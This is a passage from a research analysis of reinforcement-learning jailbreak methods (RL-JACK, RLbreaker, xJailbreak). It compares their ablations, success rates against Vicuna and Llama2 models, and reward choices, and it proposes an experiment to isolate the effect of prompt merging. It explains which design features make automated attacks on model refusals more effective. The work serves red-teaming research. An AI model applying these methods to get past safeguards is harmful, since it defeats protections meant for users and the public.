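The cap of 10,000 queries per method is harder to interpret. RLbreaker could try up to 1,000 starting texts per request against Llama2-70b-chat, with five steps for each, so two failed requests could use all 10,000 queries. About 152 requests failed, so either the cap ended most of these searches early or it did not cover all of the testing.

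### What RL-JACK's ablation isolates

Chen and colleagues tested four ablations of RL-JACK, each with one part removed or replaced to find out how much that part contributes. In these tests, a request counts as a success if the reply contains no refusal phrase.

| Version | What differs from the full system | Vicuna-7b | Llama2-70b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Nothing | 89.7% | 62.5% |
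| Refusal-phrase reward | The reward | 69.7% | 40.3% |
| A language model picks the actions | The agent and what it sees | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Random choice of action | The agent | 2.0% | 0% |
| One token at a time | The agent, the actions and the reward | 0% | 0% |

Neither the experiments nor the appendices include a version without merging. The closest thing to evidence of smooth transitions is a diagram of one example, in which two prompts look more alike after crossover.

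The cleanest comparison changes only the reward. On both targets, the agent trained on the refusal-phrase check did about 20 percentage points worse on that same check than the agent trained on similarity. This supports the argument for a dense reward.

The similarity reward also remained effective when some reference answers were corrupted. In a separate test with RLbreaker, Chen and colleagues replaced a share of the reference answers with a refusal, so for those requests the agent received the highest reward when the target refused. The success rate against Llama2-7b-chat fell only from 74.1% to 72.5% when a tenth of the answers were replaced, and to 71.3% when a fifth were.

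In the version where a language model picks the actions, Vicuna-13b made the choices and could read the target's latest reply and the history of the episode, neither of which RL-JACK's own agent sees. Its poor result shows that a weak model chose badly even with more information, but not what the trained agent would have done with that information.

### Does the gap over random choice show that order matters?

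The random agent's results provide some indirect evidence about merging. If every action rewrote the whole prompt, each step would be an independent attempt. The random agent picks each of the ten actions a tenth of the time, so learning which one to pick could then raise the success rate at most tenfold. On Vicuna-7b that would be from 2% to 20%, but the trained agent reached 89.7%.

Taken at face value, this means that later steps built on earlier ones. Merging would make that possible, as would the three actions that edit the current prompt directly. That dependence would be the paper's best evidence that RL-JACK faces a truly sequential problem.

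But the random agent's result is hard to believe. If random choice almost never succeeds against Llama2-70b-chat, an agent with the refusal-phrase reward would have almost nothing to learn from at first, and it is difficult to see how it reached 40.3% within 10,000 queries. The random agent's 2.00% is also exactly one in 50, whereas 2% of 320 is 6.4, so the test may have been smaller. The trained agent gets five versions of the prompt at each step in testing, and the paper doesn't specify whether the random agent did. In the later xJailbreak experiments by Lee and colleagues, which used other targets and a revised set of actions, random choice did nearly as well as the trained agent on most targets.

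RL-JACK's transfer results are better evidence that the choice of action matters, because they compare only trained agents. An agent trained on Llama2-70b-chat succeeded on 62.5% of requests against that model, while one trained on Vicuna-7b succeeded on 9.4%. Agents trained on any of the four models succeeded on 89% to 93% of requests against Vicuna-7b. Which policy the agent had learned therefore made a large difference only against the harder target, Llama2-70b-chat.

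Reporting the step at which each episode succeeded would help settle the question. RL-JACK doesn't merge anything at the first step, so successes at that step can't be due to merging.

### The smallest steps failed completely

The agent that added one token at a time made the smallest steps in the ablation and never succeeded, so small steps are not enough on their own. Its actions and network were also different, so its failure doesn't show that the steps were too small. Its reward, the refusal-phrase check, was different too, but that can't explain the failure by itself, because the ten-action agent with the same reward succeeded on 69.7% of requests against Vicuna-7b.

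The RLbreaker paper is also inconsistent about the token agent's reward in its version of this test. The main text describes a similarity reward, while the appendix describes the refusal-phrase check. If the main text is right, the agent failed even with a dense reward, which would be stronger evidence against token-level actions. The paper gives the rest of this ablation only as a chart without error bars, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs of the same agent.

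### The helper model matters more than the paper claims

In Chen and colleagues' own results, RL-JACK's success rate depended on the choice of helper model, although they describe the method as insensitive to it. Replacing Vicuna-13b with GPT-3.5 reduced success from 89.7% to 68.8% against Vicuna-7b, and from about 55% to 41% against Llama2-7b-chat. The drop on Vicuna-7b was as large as the one from using the refusal-phrase reward. Changing the helper barely affected average similarity on Vicuna-7b, which went from 0.724 to 0.717, and this may be why the change looked harmless.

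GPT-3.5 was generally the more capable model, so poor writing ability is unlikely to be the cause. It may have refused some of the rewriting or toned it down because of its own safety training.

A different helper model may also keep more or less of the current text when it merges or paraphrases. The drop in success could come from larger steps, smaller steps or worse prompts, and telling these apart would require measured distances.

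RL-JACK's agent is also tested under a different transition function from the one it was trained under. In the published test procedure, GPT-3.5 does the merging instead of the helper model, and the helper model's output is random rather than repeatable.

### RLbreaker succeeds without a merging rule

RLbreaker lets its agent choose whether to use crossover, yet it had a higher judged success rate than RL-JACK on three of the five targets they share. So compulsory merging isn't necessary for a high success rate, at least against those models.

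Several features of RLbreaker's setup could each hide a benefit from smoother steps, so this result is not evidence against merging. RLbreaker keeps the test request out of the edits, starts from texts that people had already written to get past refusals, and can start again from another text when an episode fails. It also used a different helper model and a different judge.

Yoon and colleagues later reran RLbreaker on newer models for TrailBlazer. They changed what the agent remembers but not its actions, so their experiments provide an independent check on RLbreaker without testing step size.

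Lee and colleagues changed the reward, encoder and helper model together, so comparing xJailbreak with RL-JACK can't isolate the effect of merging either. They also criticise earlier systems for lacking sensitivity analysis. That is fair for training settings such as the discount factor, but Chen and colleagues did vary the success threshold, encoder and helper model.

### A test that would isolate merging

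The missing experiment would train the same agent with and without merging, holding the actions, reward, encoder, helper model, target and query budget constant. But simply deleting the merge would be a poor control, because RL-JACK's merge also adds a second round of rewriting, repeats the test request to the helper model, and instructs it to produce at most 200 words. Each of these could improve a prompt even if keeping the old text had no effect.

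Three versions would separate these effects. They would differ only when the agent switches to a new setting.

| Version | What the helper model does with the new setting | Does it use the current prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | Rewrites it once more | No |
| Merge | Combines it with the current prompt | Yes |
| Shuffled merge | Combines it with a prompt for the same request from another episode | No |

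In every version, the helper model would see the test request again and have the same word limit. If merging beat both alternatives, the likely reason would be that it keeps the current prompt. If the shuffled merge did equally well, the benefit would come from mixing two settings, not from continuity.

In the ball example, suppose the current prompt is about a shopkeeper and the agent switches to a museum. The ordinary merge would combine the museum with the shopkeeper. The shuffled merge might instead combine it with a classroom from an earlier episode, which gives an equally rich prompt but discards any progress the agent has made in the current episode.

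The experiment should also confirm that merging shortens the steps. A suitable measure is the average embedding distance over the $N$ steps at which the agent changes setting:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left[1 - \cos\left(\phi(p_{t-1}), \phi(p_t)\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{t-1}$ and $p_t$ are consecutive prompts and $\phi$ is a text encoder, preferably not the one the agent uses. If merging does not reduce $D$, the helper model is not working as the design assumes, and the success rates provide no evidence about smoothness.

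Correlating step size with success in existing training records would take less work but would be misleading. RL-JACK paraphrases the prompt whenever the agent repeats an action, which produces a small step, and the agent may repeat actions that are likely to work. Small steps would then correlate with success even if they did not cause it.

Running each version with a random agent as well would show whether merging helps the agent learn or just produces better prompts. If $T$ is the trained agent's success rate and $R$ the random agent's, the part that depends on learning is

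$$(T_{\text{merge}} - T_{\text{rewrite}}) - (R_{\text{merge}} - R_{\text{rewrite}})$$

If merging raised the trained agent from 50% to 65% and the random agent from 20% to 25%, the trained agent would gain 10 percentage points more than the random one. If merging raised both by 15 points, it would improve the prompts without making learning easier.

Each version would need more than one training run. When Chen and colleagues switched RL-JACK to a smaller encoder, success against Llama2-7b-chat rose from about 55% to 72%, and a single run can't show how much of that was chance. If success rates typically varied by 8 points between identical runs, reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about ten runs per version. With three versions, the trained agents would need up to 300,000 queries in total. RL-JACK took 421 minutes against Vicuna-7b, and thirty runs of that length would take about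 210 hours of computing, which is feasible for a research group.

Researchers would first need to correct the reward, since an objective that rewards longer episodes could interact with merging. They could start with a target model that has a harmless rule, such as not naming the colour of a ball, because a few lines of code can check its replies without error. They could also build two simulated targets, one that breaks its rule only when a prompt has two particular features and another that breaks it when a prompt has either feature alone. Merging should help against the simulated target that requires both features and make little difference against the other.
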